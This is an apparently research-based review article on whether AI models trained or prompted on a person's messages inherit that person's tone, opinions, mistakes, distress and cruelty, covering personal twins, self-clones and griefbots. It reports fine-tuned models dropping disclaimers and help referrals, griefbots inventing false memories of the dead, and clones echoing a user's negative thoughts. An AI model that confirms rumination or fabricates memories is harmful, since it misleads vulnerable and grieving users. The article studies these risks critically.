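No imitation fooled the friends consistently. They ranked the volunteer's real answer first more often than any other, and significantly preferred it to the best imitation. The strangers significantly preferred the answers of the untuned model with memory to the volunteer's own. A stranger who has only a short profile can judge only whether an answer suits someone of that age and occupation, so a model that gives typical answers for that group may seem more authentic than the person.

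### Why style and opinions can separate

The split probably arises because nearly every message shows the volunteer's tone, but only a handful may discuss where to live. Fine-tuning would then copy the tone better than the opinions about where to live, just as it would copy Ruth's sign-off well and her tax mistake badly. Retrieval needs only one relevant message, provided the software finds it.

Guo and colleagues tested only one person and one small model. They chose LoRA because full fine-tuning made the model much worse, but their rank-4 adapter was tiny and changed only two kinds of weight matrices. A larger adapter might have learned more of the volunteer's opinions. Fine-tuning can give a model new opinions when the training data contains them often enough, as Graham and colleagues showed with 200 answers about economics.

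Retrieval doesn't guarantee a representative opinion either. When asked about favourite films, the model with retrieval alone listed action and fantasy, such as *The Lord of the Rings*. With both the adapter and retrieval, it listed mostly science fiction, such as *Interstellar*. The volunteer may well like both, but the answers give different impressions of their taste.

Adding retrieval to Ruth's fine-tuned model could therefore bring back an error that it had barely learned in fine-tuning. If a client asks the tax question, the software may find an old email with her wrong answer, and the model may repeat it. Her prejudice is harder to retrieve, because five similar emails may not include enough replies to both women and men to show the pattern.

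Retrieval can also bring back opinions that the person no longer holds. When the researchers extended the history available to their best system one year at a time, its answers became closer in wording to the volunteer's until the history reached about eight years. Beyond that, the similarity stopped improving and fell slightly. They suspect the oldest messages were out of date.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models, all prompted, on social media posts, chat messages and characters from novels. The models were best at matching a person's vocabulary and opinions and worst at matching tone and recalling facts from the person's history. Their success with opinions and weakness in tone fit the pattern for untuned models in the volunteer's case. But they also matched vocabulary well, which is part of style, and recalled facts poorly, although recall is supposed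 to be the advantage of putting someone's writing in the prompt. The categories "style" and "substance" may therefore be too coarse. The paper's conclusion also lists unstable opinions among the models' failings, which contradicts its results, so its finding about opinions needs some caution.

In the same benchmark, GPT-5 was better at recognising what a person would write than at writing it. It picked the real reply from four options 71% of the time. When it wrote its own reply, a judge model rated that reply more like the person than three decoys only 54% of the time for chat messages and 39% for social media posts. The tests of personal chess models measured only prediction, so they don't show whether a model that predicts a player's blunders would also make them when playing.

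### Three minutes with a friend's model

Conversation is a harder test than single answers because a model has to stay consistent. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built models of 12 people and recruited 114 judges who knew them. Each judge exchanged messages for three minutes with either the real person or a model, then said which it was and gave a rating from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Some conversations started from a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from a personal one, such as a favourite holiday.

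| Conversation partner | Judged human | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 42% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned, with memory | 44% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

A small fine-tuned model did better than much larger prompted ones, which tended to be too polished and enthusiastic. The memory system, which summarised years of messages and looked up relevant events, seemed to help with personal topics but not general ones, although the differences could be due to chance. The researchers didn't include an untuned Llama, so we can't tell from the table how much of the result came from training on the person's writing.

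Shi and colleagues treat the general topics as a test of style, but answering a question about pineapple on pizza also requires an opinion. A friend who knows that Ruth hates it would notice if her model defended it. The researchers also found that the fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject or reversed an opinion mid-conversation. They think this comes from the training data, because people's messages often respond to outside events that the transcript doesn't include. A model that argues both sides of a question within three minutes has learned how someone talks but not a stable version of what they think.

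### The Personal Imitation Game

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test in which a model competes against the person it imitates or one of that person's friends. A judge chats by text with two anonymous players for up to ten minutes about a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. One player is supposed to be a friend of the judge, the other is pretending to be that friend, and the judge has to decide which is which.

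The system modelled the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro without fine-tuning, with a long prompt that contained his personality test results, a description of his writing habits, a 2,400-word autobiography and 50 passages retrieved from an archive of about 434,000 messages. The judges were 20 of his friends, who had known him for six and a half years on average. They didn't know until afterwards that an AI was playing.

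Judges chose the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10 rounds, and correctly chose the author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance. With so few rounds, significance would have required at least 9 out of 10 or 15 out of 20. The study therefore doesn't show that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that his friends can tell it from him.

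People weren't much better at recognising one another. When all three players were human, judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also consistent with guessing. If a friend can pass for Ruth for ten minutes without acquiring flaws such as her trouble with percentages, a model can too.

The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. Several judges thought the imitation overdid the author's style, with too many emojis, the same "Yo bruh" opening three times, and a favourite exclamation early in the chat that he normally saves for the end. But other habits were missing. The system ignored a judge who called it incompetent, which the judge found suspicious because the author "would've pushed back". Another judge said the author would have been more proactive.

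So the same system seems to have exaggerated the author's quirks but lost his readiness to argue. The prompt may partly explain this. It listed his most distinctive writing habits, which probably led the model to overuse them. It also told the model to stay on topic, which Wellyanto and colleagues think could have discouraged disagreement. A model fine-tuned on his messages would have had no such list, and might have learned from the messages when and how often he uses a phrase.

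Readiness to argue could be a flaw, depending on whether it comes from healthy self-respect or from a temper that frightens people. A test of vocabulary and emojis wouldn't detect that a model lacked this habit, but a friend noticed after a single insult.

### People as judges of their own models

Ruth knows her own opinions, including ones she has never told her friends. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to judge a model's attempts to answer as them. The participants had chatted with an AI companion for a month, and the prompted model drew on those conversations. They were most likely to accept an answer when it matched both which side they were on and how strongly they held that view. The model sometimes exaggerated their values. When it filled in a questionnaire for them, it tended to overestimate how much they valued independence and underestimate how much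 they valued tradition.

This is another reason to measure how strongly a model expresses an opinion. A model may correctly report that Ruth prefers apprenticeships to degrees, but if it adds that degrees are worthless, she may not recognise herself. On the question about cities, four of the five imitations leaned the same way as the volunteer and differed mainly in how firmly they did so.

But people are poor judges of their own flaws. Ruth thinks £96 is the correct price, so she would approve of a model that gives it and might reject one that gives £100. If her model's reply steered a woman towards office work, Ruth might call it unfair and unlike her, even if it closely matched dozens of her emails.

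### Errors that judges don't notice

A friend of Ruth's could notice that the model lacks her tax mistake only if the test included a question about the tax. The tax comes up in about 12 of her 3,000 emails, or 0.4%. If a researcher draws 60 requests at random from her mail, the same number the volunteer's friends judged, the chance that none involves the tax is 0.996⁶⁰, or about 79%.

Even an unusually attentive judge would therefore learn little from the model's success. Suppose a model of Ruth passes the test half the time if it has copied the mistake. If it hasn't, it passes equally often when no tax question comes up, but the friend always rejects it when one does. Its chance of passing is then 0.5 × 0.79, or about 39%. For someone who began with even odds that the mistake had transferred, a pass raises the probability to

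0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.39) ≈ 56%

Real friends are less attentive than this, and most have never seen Ruth's invoices. Some might even count the mistake against the model, because they know her as a competent builder and £100 could seem more like her than £96. Similarly, the experts who preferred the model's answer about robots to Dennett's were comparing each answer with their own picture of him. If friends have a flattering picture of someone, a model that leaves out the person's flaws scores better on a recognition test. A model that exaggerates the person's temper may score better if that is mainly what friends remember.

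Researchers also tend to remove possible flaws before anyone judges the model, usually for good reasons. Schwitzgebel and colleagues discarded one of the Dennett model's answers as potentially offensive. Shi and colleagues filtered repetitive phrases and very one-sided exchanges out of their training data. For the Personal Imitation Game, the lead author deleted sensitive conversations from his archive to protect the people in them. If he has ever been cruel or unfair to someone in writing, he may have deleted the messages that showed it.

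## Whether depression, anxiety and other distress carry over

When a client hasn't replied by evening, Ruth writes that he has "obviously had enough" of her. A model fine-tuned on her emails could copy this distress in two separate ways. It could sound unhappy, as in "I'm worn out, but he's probably just busy". Or it could assume the worst about the silence, as she does, while sounding cheerful, as in "He's gone to someone else, so let's move on". It could also do neither and suggest a friendly reminder, as an ordinary chatbot might.

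None of this requires the model to feel anything. If Ruth's daughter one day uses a griefbot of her mother, and after a week without messages it accuses her of rejecting it, she receives that accusation whether or not the bot experiences anything.

### How depression shows in writing

The best-known sign of depression in writing is frequent use of "I", "me" and "my". *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations from 3,758 people and found an overall correlation of 0.13. Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues found that the link became much weaker once they accounted for people's general tendency towards negative emotions. Frequent use of these pronouns is therefore probably a sign of proneness to distress rather than depression in particular.

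Absolutist words such as "always" and "totally" are another sign of distress. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone (2018) measured how often 19 of these words appeared in posts by more than 6,400 members of 63 internet forums in *In an Absolute State*. The words made up 0.97% of the text in control forums, 1.45% in forums about depression or anxiety, and 1.80% in forums about suicidal thoughts. A 200-word post would therefore contain about two of them in a control forum and three in a depression or anxiety forum.

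The raw averages and spreads give a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations between depression and control forums, so a random member of a depression forum would use more of these words than a random control member about 64% of the time. The paper reports a difference of more than 3 standard deviations, which would mean that the two groups hardly overlap, but that figure comes from a statistical model that groups members by forum.

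A stronger sign is the habit of reading ambiguous events negatively, as Ruth does with silent clients. Mayr, Salemink and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretation biases in child and youth depression*, combined 22 results from 4,763 children and adolescents and found a correlation of 0.34 between this habit and depression, similar to the figure for adults. Most of these studies gave people ambiguous situations to interpret. The habit is harder to measure in someone's emails, because a reader may not know what really happened, such as whether a silent client was in fact fed up.

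Combining many signs doesn't help much. Kelley, Ní Mhaonaigh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, collected a year of tweets from 1,006 people who had filled in nine mental health questionnaires. A program trained on the language of some of them explained 2.5% of the variation in depression among the rest. It predicted social anxiety just as well and generalised anxiety slightly better, although they had trained it only to predict depression.

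If two quantities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that someone above average on one is also above average on the other is

1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| Sign | Correlation with depression | Differences in depression explained | Chance that someone above average on the sign is above average on depression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I", "me" and "my" | 0.13 | 1.7% | 54% |
| Many features of tweets combined | 0.16 | 2.5% | 55% |
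| Negative interpretation, under-18s | 0.34 | 12% | 61% |

A coin toss would give 50%, so none of these signs can tell anyone whether Ruth is depressed.

Other researchers report better results. The meta-analysis *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* gives an average accuracy of 80%, with 84% for structured clinical interviews and 70% for open conversations between patients and therapists. Interviewers often ask directly about mood, which people rarely discuss in work emails. Accuracy also depends on how researchers decide who counts as depressed. When Kelley and colleagues used depression-related keywords in people's tweets to decide this, their program was right 84% of the time, compared with only 57% when they used the questionnaire.

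Even 80% accuracy is low for judging one person. If a program correctly classifies 80% of depressed writers and 80% of the others, and one writer in ten is depressed, then among 1,000 writers it flags 80 of the 100 who are depressed and 180 of the 900 who aren't. Only 31% of the people it flags are depressed.

### The effect of topic

The signs of depression in someone's writing also depend on the topic. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) asked 457 students to write for three minutes about either the saddest or the happiest experience they could think of. Among those who wrote about a sad experience, students with more depressive symptoms used slightly more negative language (a correlation of 0.17) and more first-person pronouns (0.15). Neither link appeared among those who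 wrote about a happy one.

The topic had a much larger effect. First-person pronouns made up 10.5% of the words in sad stories and 8.3% in happy ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Within the sad stories, a student one standard deviation above average for depression (higher than about 84% of the others) would be expected to use only about 0.6 percentage points more of these pronouns than average. A researcher who compared Ruth's emails about unpaid invoices with her model's answers about holidays could easily take a difference caused by the topic as a sign that the model had lost her distress.

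In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression and anxiety*, O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues (2025) collected eight kinds of text from 218 adults, including private messages, emotion diaries and a letter inviting a friend on holiday. No linguistic feature was consistently linked to depression or anxiety, either across the tasks or when people repeated the same task. However, everyone in the trial had at least moderate symptoms when they joined, and differences between mildly and severely depressed people are harder to detect than differences between depressed people and everyone else.

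These weak correlations limit what anyone can conclude about Ruth from her emails, but a model can still learn how often she writes "I", whatever the reason for her habit. A high transfer ratio for "I" is therefore evidence of copied style but little evidence of distress. A better test is to give Ruth and her model the same ambiguous events and count how often each responds with the worst interpretation.

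### Training a model on unhealthy choices

Milano and Marocco (2026) tested whether fine-tuning can give a model such a habit in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. They had a language model write 1,000 everyday scenarios for depression and 1,000 for paranoia, based on symptoms listed in DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Each scenario came with two healthy and two unhealthy responses. An unhealthy response to a party invitation was to stay away because "I'll just bring everyone down anyway". In a paranoia scenario where a neighbour looks at the house, an unhealthy response was to assume surveillance and close the blinds.

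Milano and Marocco then used LoRA to fine-tune two open chatbots, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. They trained the models to answer with only the number of an unhealthy response. The loss covered only that number, so the models were never trained to write gloomy sentences, although they read many among the options. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies to choose the healthy responses.

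Next, the researchers asked the models to complete sentences from a psychological test, such as "I feel" and "People are". For "I feel", the model trained on healthy choices gave "grateful" a probability of 40% and "excited" 9%. The model trained on depressive choices favoured "tired" (8%), "sad" (5%) and "nothing" (4%), but these total only 17%, so most of the probability went to other words. The paranoia models also completed some sentences with words like "death" and "dying", which chatbots usually avoid.

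To measure the size of the change, Milano and Marocco compared the probabilities that the two kinds of model gave to the next word:

D = Σ P_healthy(y) log (P_healthy(y) ÷ P_unhealthy(y))

As in the earlier comparison of Ruth with her model, zero would mean an exact match.

| Unhealthy training | Model | Sentences about self and others | Factual sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depression | Llama | 0.88 | 0.50 |
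| Depression | Qwen | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| Paranoia | Llama | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Paranoia | Qwen | 1.44 | 0.36 |

The averages come from ten prompts, so they are imprecise. The change was larger for sentences about people than for factual sentences like "The capital of France is", but in Llama's depression training the factual sentences still changed more than half as much as the sentences about people. The comparison with healthy training also exaggerates the effect of the unhealthy training, because the healthy training probably made its models more cheerful than an ordinary chatbot. Calculating a transfer ratio would require the untrained base model's scores.

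### Depression and paranoia as separate patterns

Milano and Marocco also gave the models questionnaires that clinicians use for depression and paranoia. They stopped each model just before it answered, looked at the probabilities of only the permitted options, and added up those for the options that indicate illness. For Qwen, they tested two extra controls, one trained to choose at random and one trained to choose negative responses not based on any diagnosis.

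| What Qwen learned to choose | Depression score | Paranoia score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Negative responses in general | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Compared with the healthy version, depressive training raised the depression score by 0.75 but the paranoia score by only 0.11. Paranoid training had roughly the opposite effect, raising paranoia much more than depression. Anxiety was less separate from depression, since the depressed model scored about 0.80 on it.

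The model trained on general negativity is the most informative control. Its depression score was almost as high as the depressed model's, a difference well within the margin of error. So a high depression score doesn't show that a model has learned anything specific to depression. Only the low paranoia score distinguishes the depressed model from the generally negative one. If Ruth's emails are merely full of complaints, a model trained on them might look depressed on a questionnaire.

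The questionnaires also resemble the training in that the model picks a numbered option, so a model that has practised picking the worst option may keep doing so. The sentence completions don't share this format, so they are better evidence that the change reached ordinary language. The training prompts apparently told the models to choose the unhealthy option. This makes the spread beyond the training task more surprising, because training on insecure code had no broad effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code.

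### What happened to the safety messages

When Milano and Marocco prompted Qwen without fine-tuning to act paranoid, it broke character to state that, as an AI, it wasn't really experiencing paranoia, and it often ended by urging the user to seek professional help. The fine-tuned version did neither. When asked whether people were trying to harm it, it described a boss who was giving it the silent treatment and friends who were spreading rumours, though the question hadn't mentioned a boss or friends.

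The paper gives examples of this difference but no rates, so it's unclear how often the fine-tuned models still refused or added a warning. The questionnaires can't show this either, because their scoring left the models no way to refuse. Still, the examples suggest that studies of prompted twins could miss the problem. For example, a fine-tuned twin of a paranoid man may tell his family that the neighbours are watching, while a prompted twin may keep reminding them that it's a chatbot.

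### From invented scenarios to a real diary

These results show that fine-tuning can produce a distress pattern, but the training data differed from a diary in several ways. A language model generated the data, possibly from stereotypes of depression, and no clinician checked it. It did not describe any particular person. All 1,000 answers were unhealthy, whereas a depressed person accepts some invitations and gets through many ordinary days. Diary entries about healthy days might weaken a depressive pattern, just as ordinary answers weakened the political slant in Graham and colleagues' models.

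Milano and Marocco call for tests on real clinical transcripts. A direct test would fine-tune a model on the diary of someone with known symptoms, then compare its interpretations with the writer's and the base model's. The work on personal models hasn't included such a test. Guo and colleagues had ten years of a volunteer's private messages, but neither they nor Panza's developers measured distress. Much fine-tuning for mental health has a different purpose. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes systems whose developers train a model on counselling conversations to make it write like a good helper.

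Until someone tests this directly, it's reasonable to expect partial transfer. Fine-tuning can change how a model interprets events, without the disclaimers that interrupt imitations produced by prompting. But Ruth's remarks about silent clients appear in only a small share of her emails, and most chatbots start out interpreting events far more optimistically than she does.

### A bad year in the corpus

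Distress also comes and goes, and a corpus may come mostly from one period. Suppose that Ruth assumed the worst about a silent client 60% of the time during one terrible year and 10% of the time in the nine other years. She may have written more in the bad year, since Kelley and colleagues found that people with more symptoms of depression tended to tweet more. If she sent twice as many of these emails that year, the average over the whole corpus is

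(2 × 60% + 9 × 10%) ÷ 11 ≈ 19%

A model that copied the corpus exactly would assume the worst 19% of the time, which was not Ruth's rate in any year. If only the emails from the bad year survived, the figure would be 60%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would widen the gap. With only one alternative reply, the model of all ten years would assume the worst about 5% of the time and seem completely recovered, while the model of the bad year would do so 69% of the time, making it permanently worse than Ruth was in her worst year.

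Adding the date to each training email could help, because the model could then learn different habits for different years. But the builder would still have to choose which year's habits the model should use.

Some signs of distress seem to persist after recovery. Al-Mosaiwi and Johnstone found that people in recovery forums, who mostly felt they were no longer depressed and often wrote encouraging posts, still used more absolutist words than the control groups. Mayr and colleagues cite studies in which people kept interpreting things negatively after a depressive episode ended. A model that shows this habit after its writer has recovered may therefore still be a partly accurate imitation of her.

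Other signs of distress vary with the period of a person's life. *Paint it Black*, a study of Vincent van Gogh's letters, found that his use of "I" and similar words rose gradually after he moved to Arles, in the last years of his life, but not before the move. The researchers caution that this can't prove he was depressed. Still, a model fine-tuned only on the later letters would learn to write like a more self-focused Van Gogh than one fine-tuned only on the earlier letters, and neither model would show that he had changed.

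### Following a change of mood

In principle, retrieval could handle change better than fine-tuning, because the database can keep the date of every entry. *CloneMem* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten invented people. A language model first planned each person's life over one to three years, including changes in mood and opinion, and then wrote matching diaries, social media posts and messages. The researchers asked retrieval systems 1,183 questions, each phrased as if a close friend were asking on a particular date.

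The simplest system, which stores entries separately and looks up the ones most similar to the question, generally found relevant material better than two systems that organise or consolidate memories. With GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved items, it still found only 28% of the relevant entries on average. It found the smallest share for questions about how something had developed over time, because the evidence was scattered over months. The model still answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, so it often needed only part of the evidence.

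One of the invented people, Lao Shen, is a marketing director in a midlife crisis who sits in his car to avoid going home. Later he opens up to his wife. In his diary, the change comes when he realises that his "act" of being strong is hurting the family. Asked what had changed, one system answered that his daughter had shown him a drawing in which he always had his back turned, but the record contains no such drawing. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model fell back on a familiar story about a child who brings a father to his senses.

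In another case, Lao Shen had browsed job sites for two weeks without settling on a single company, but the system's answer was that he had contacted old classmates about consulting firms. Indecision is one of the depression symptoms that Milano and Marocco built into their scenarios, and the answer replaced it with progress. These are single examples chosen to illustrate errors, and the lives in them were tidier than real ones. But they show how a twin's description of someone's mood could be correct and still be wrong about what caused it or whether anything had improved.

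### Chatbots that copy their own user

Whether distress carries over matters most when people talk to a model of themselves. The artist Michelle Huang used GPT-3 and her childhood diaries to simulate conversations with her younger self. Shirvani and colleagues interviewed professionals and prospective users, who could imagine several benefits from such self-clones. Therapists already ask clients to write letters to themselves, or to speak to an empty chair as if part of themselves were sitting in it, and a clone could answer them. One professional thought that hearing the inner critic from outside might let people "see how silly the self-critic is".

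In a virtual reality experiment that Shirvani and colleagues cite, people who alternated between speaking as themselves and as their own counsellor reported more change than people who talked to a scripted counsellor. But they supplied both sides of the conversation and could say something kinder as the counsellor, which a clone trained on their usual way of thinking might not do.

The main worry about rumination, in which a person goes over the same negative thoughts again and again, is that the clone will agree with those thoughts. If Ruth tells her clone that a client has had enough of her and it agrees, someone else seems to have confirmed her suspicion. One professional feared a "depressive spiral", and a prospective user an "echo chamber of negative thoughts". The clone's familiar voice could make this worse, because people may take its reply as knowledge of what they really think.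 But a clone that is always positive could seem dismissive to a depressed user, or flatter someone who needs to hear criticism.

A clone that learns from its conversations must also decide how quickly to change. In a simple version, it updates its picture of the user's mood each day by

new picture = (1 − a) × old picture + a × today's mood

If the clone closes half the gap to the user's current mood each day (a = 0.5), three bad days move it seven eighths of the way to the bad mood. If it closes 2% of the gap each day (a = 0.02), it needs about 34 days to move halfway, so it would still sound depressed weeks after the user had begun to feel better. One professional asked whether a clone would "only exist as if it's day one" while the client improved. Shirvani and colleagues suggest updating the clone after repeated patterns rather than after a single disclosure, which would reduce the effect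 of one bad evening but not of a bad month.

They also propose several safeguards:

- A professional checks whether a self-clone suits the user, and supervises its use for anything as serious as trauma.
- The designers plan in advance how the clone will break out of a repetitive negative conversation.
- The clone asks users to check their assumptions against an outside view, and directs them to human help when needed.
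- Vulnerable users may have time limits on their sessions.

The study did not test these proposed safeguards on a working self-clone. The interviewees responded to descriptions and imagined scenarios, and nearly all the professionals had little or no experience with AI tools. The safeguards are also meant for people with mild symptoms, so they may not be enough for someone with severe depression.

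The most far-reaching suggestion is to make the clone deliberately inaccurate. One professional objected that a perfect copy would include all the client's insecurities, fears and judgements, and some prospective users wanted a wiser version of themselves. Such a clone would have a transfer ratio near 1 for voice and near 0 for negative interpretation.

Deleting gloomy sentences from a user's diary before training may not be enough to keep the model from becoming gloomy. Milano and Marocco's experiment suggests this, since their models took on a gloomier outlook after learning only which responses to choose. If the diary still shows the user turning down every invitation, the model may generate gloomy reasons for refusing.

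## Whether a faithful copy of the flaws helps or hurts the people who talk to it

Deciding whether to make a model kinder than the person it imitates is harder for a griefbot than for a self-clone, because the dead person can't object to the changes and the mourner who wants them may be someone that person hurt.

Len, an imaginary retired joiner, left behind 1,200 text messages to his daughter Carol. He loved her, but 480 of the messages contain a cutting remark. Carol fine-tunes a model on them and tells it she got the promotion she wanted. A faithful model might reply, "About time. Your cousin managed it at thirty." A softened one might reply, "I'm so proud of you, love", which Len never wrote to her. The insult could hurt her as much as his real ones did, while the praise would make him seem kinder than the father she knew.

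### Whether to keep Len's harshness

Len's highest praise was "Not bad", and it meant something to Carol because she seldom got it. Suppose he wrote it about 30% of her real achievements and 1% of everything else. A "Not bad" then made the odds that she had achieved something real 30 times higher. If a softened model praises 98% of her achievements and 95% of everything else, its praise multiplies those odds by only 1.03, so she learns almost nothing from it. A faithful model avoids this if it has learned what impressed Len as well as how rarely he gave praise.

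A softened model could also undermine what Carol knows about her childhood. If she spent years trying to convince her relatives that her father was cruel to her, a bot that is gentle with everyone supports their version.

*Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* gives the example of a teenager who may forget how it felt to have her father's love and guidance. A copy with his tone, jokes and advice could remind her of the values he taught her. The example assumes a loving father, but it may apply to Len too. Len's fault-finding hurt Carol, but it probably also taught her to refuse sloppy work, and a model without it might not remind her of that standard. Buben (2025), in *Digital Replacement of the Dead*, asks whether people are right to worry that software will replace the dead. The worry with a softened Len is that Carol might come to prefer the model to her father.

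On the other hand, a faithful model writes new insults as well as repeating Len's old ones, and the new ones might be about Carol's divorce or her children. If she exchanged 40 messages a day with it, it would produce another 480 cutting remarks in a month, and if the service also sent messages unprompted, she couldn't choose when to read them. The real Len could apologise, or mellow with age. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* concludes that relationships with such bots lack key ingredients of healthy human ones and don't literally continue the old relationship. If that is right, putting up with the insults does nothing for Carol's relationship with Len.

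A model that copied Len's messages perfectly would be harsher than Len, because the messages also leave out much of what made up for his flaws. He once drove four hours to mend Carol's boiler, and the only mention of it in his texts is a complaint about the traffic.

*Digital Doppelgängers* cites the philosopher Michael Cholbi's argument that people look to remember only some aspects of the dead, guided by their emotional needs. Cholbi uses this against griefbots in general, and thinks photos, videos and letters serve this purpose better. But his argument also weakens the complaint against softening a dead person's flaws, since a eulogy would leave out Len's temper too.

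A builder who doesn't consider whether to copy a father's flaws will probably produce a version kinder than he was, because most base models are polite. King's College London's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* reports that when researchers tried several commercial services, one bot in a conversation about death called the subject "a bit foggy" and suggested chatting about something cheerier.

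### Speaking as the father or about him

A bot could also talk about Len instead of speaking as him: "Your father seldom praised anyone, and he'd probably have asked what took you so long." Carol would then get the truth about him without the insult. In *Generative Ghosts* (2024), a paper on the choices that designers of such systems face, Morris and Brubaker call a bot that speaks as the dead person a reincarnation and one that speaks about the person a representation.

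Manning and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder compared the two versions with their 16 bereaved participants. Ten had chosen a grandparent and three a parent or stepparent, and the deaths had happened less than a year to more than 20 years earlier. Over Zoom, each participant chatted with each version for about 20 minutes, in random order, and then gave an interview. Both versions used prompted GPT-4, and each reply took 60 to 90 seconds because a researcher checked it first.

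Participants generally found the first-person version more vivid. One woman felt it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another thought it was "almost too real" and preferred the third-person version, which gave her some distance. But one man was uncomfortable when the ghost introduced itself as a representative of his grandfather, because it sounded like a stranger turning up to speak for his family.

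The third-person version also did little to stop people from treating it as the dead person. Several participants began to call it "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as speaking about their grandparent. One asked it for advice about his life and accepted an answer about what his grandfather would have said. No one made the opposite mistake of treating a first-person ghost as a narrator. Carol might therefore take a remark about what Len would have said almost as personally as a remark from Len.

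Manning and colleagues also found that participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. One man's ghost had his stepfather's background right, but he lost interest after a single greeting that his stepfather would never have used. A woman noticed that her grandmother would have said "mija" but not the ghost's other Spanish endearments, though she let it pass. Another participant complained that the replies were too long and dry, more like emails than texts. One participant was moved when her ghost asked whether she was looking after her own heart, "not just everyone else's", although the question contained no information about the person she had lost.

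One reason may be that participants knew how the person used to talk to them, so they could check the tone. They often couldn't tell whether the answers were true, because they were asking about things they had forgotten or had never known.

A copy can feel right without being kind, as one woman's experience shows. Her grandmother used to talk at people instead of with them, which the researchers didn't know. The third-person version produced long descriptive passages, and the woman found it more like her grandmother than the version that spoke in the first person. According to Manning and colleagues, she felt recognition more than comfort. This is the closest the study came to testing an unattractive habit, and the format produced the likeness by accident. If Carol responds in the same way, "I'm so proud of you, love" may immediately sound false to her.

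The study can't show how people react to real cruelty from a ghost. GPT-4 is polite by default, and the researcher who passed on the replies was there partly to stop harmful ones. Participants had volunteered to talk to the person they chose, and they had only one session. The paper also describes some of the relationships inconsistently. Its table lists the dead relative of the woman who found closure as her grandmother, but the text refers to her mother in one place and her sister in another. This matters because the study concludes that people judge a ghost by their own relationship with the dead person.

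### What mourners leave out

Carol might feel differently after six months than after 20 minutes. Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month, half of them for seven months or more. Most of these simulations were prompted chatbots.

These users chose what information to give the model. One woman entered the timeline of how she and her boyfriend had met and fallen in love. A man entered the phrases his friend used most. A woman who had lost her grandmother gave the bot warm memories, some regrets from her youth and details of her illnesses, but left out anything she considered private, citing an old saying that a family shouldn't spread its shame.

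Users kept editing after the conversations began, interrupting or correcting the bot when its replies sounded wrong. These moments rarely made them give up. When a bot imitating one man's uncle forgot things, the man mistook the software's fault for a trait of his uncle, deciding that forgetfulness was normal at his uncle's age.

One participant, a woman of 40, had a father somewhat like Len. When his bot didn't sound like him, she told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." But she also told the interviewers that she would gradually forget his stubborn and stern side because "I don't want my father to become like that". She wanted the bot to sound like him but be less stern. Li and Lan say their participants generally tended to idealise in this way, but they don't report how many did, and she is the only example they quote.

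The two studies don't necessarily conflict. People may notice immediately when a voice is wrong, but take longer to get over what they disliked about the person being imitated. They may also overlook a missing fault more easily than an added endearment, because a stern father has no particular reason to be stern in a conversation about the garden.

Editing by mourners complicates any attempt to find out whether models inherit flaws. Suppose Carol keeps half of Len's 720 gentler messages and a tenth of the 480 cutting ones. She then trains the model on 360 gentle messages and 48 cutting ones, so about 12% of the corpus is cutting, compared with 40% of what Len wrote. If the base model makes such remarks 2% of the time and fine-tuning copies the edited corpus exactly, the transfer ratio is

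(12 − 2) ÷ (40 − 2) ≈ 0.26

If a researcher compared the finished model with the real Len, the base model would appear to have smoothed out his flaws heavily, when Carol had done all of it. To separate the two effects, the researcher would need the messages she left out. With a prompted griefbot there may be no such record, because Carol can describe her father without mentioning his temper and never have to delete anything.

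The editor is most likely to leave in the flaws that she doesn't see as flaws. Carol will remember Len's remarks about her marriage, but she may not notice that he assumed every young man at the door was a thief, particularly if she thinks so too. His grandson could then hear it from the bot. She may also leave in remarks that hurt other people, because they never hurt her.

### A memory of a scarf

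The woman who kept her family's shame out of the chatbot of her grandmother later showed it an old photo. It replied that the day had been very windy, and that her grandmother had told her to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. She couldn't remember this, and her grandmother was dead, so she couldn't ask her. "Does this memory actually exist and I just forgot," she asked the interviewers, "or did the agent invent it?" If the photo showed her grandmother in a scarf, the chatbot could have made up the whole story from the picture.

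Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the danger here mnemonic distortion, in a paper that *Philosophy & Technology* published in November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) gives a detailed account of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. A griefbot makes new statements about the dead person. Some repeat what the person wrote, some extend the person's views, and some are inventions.
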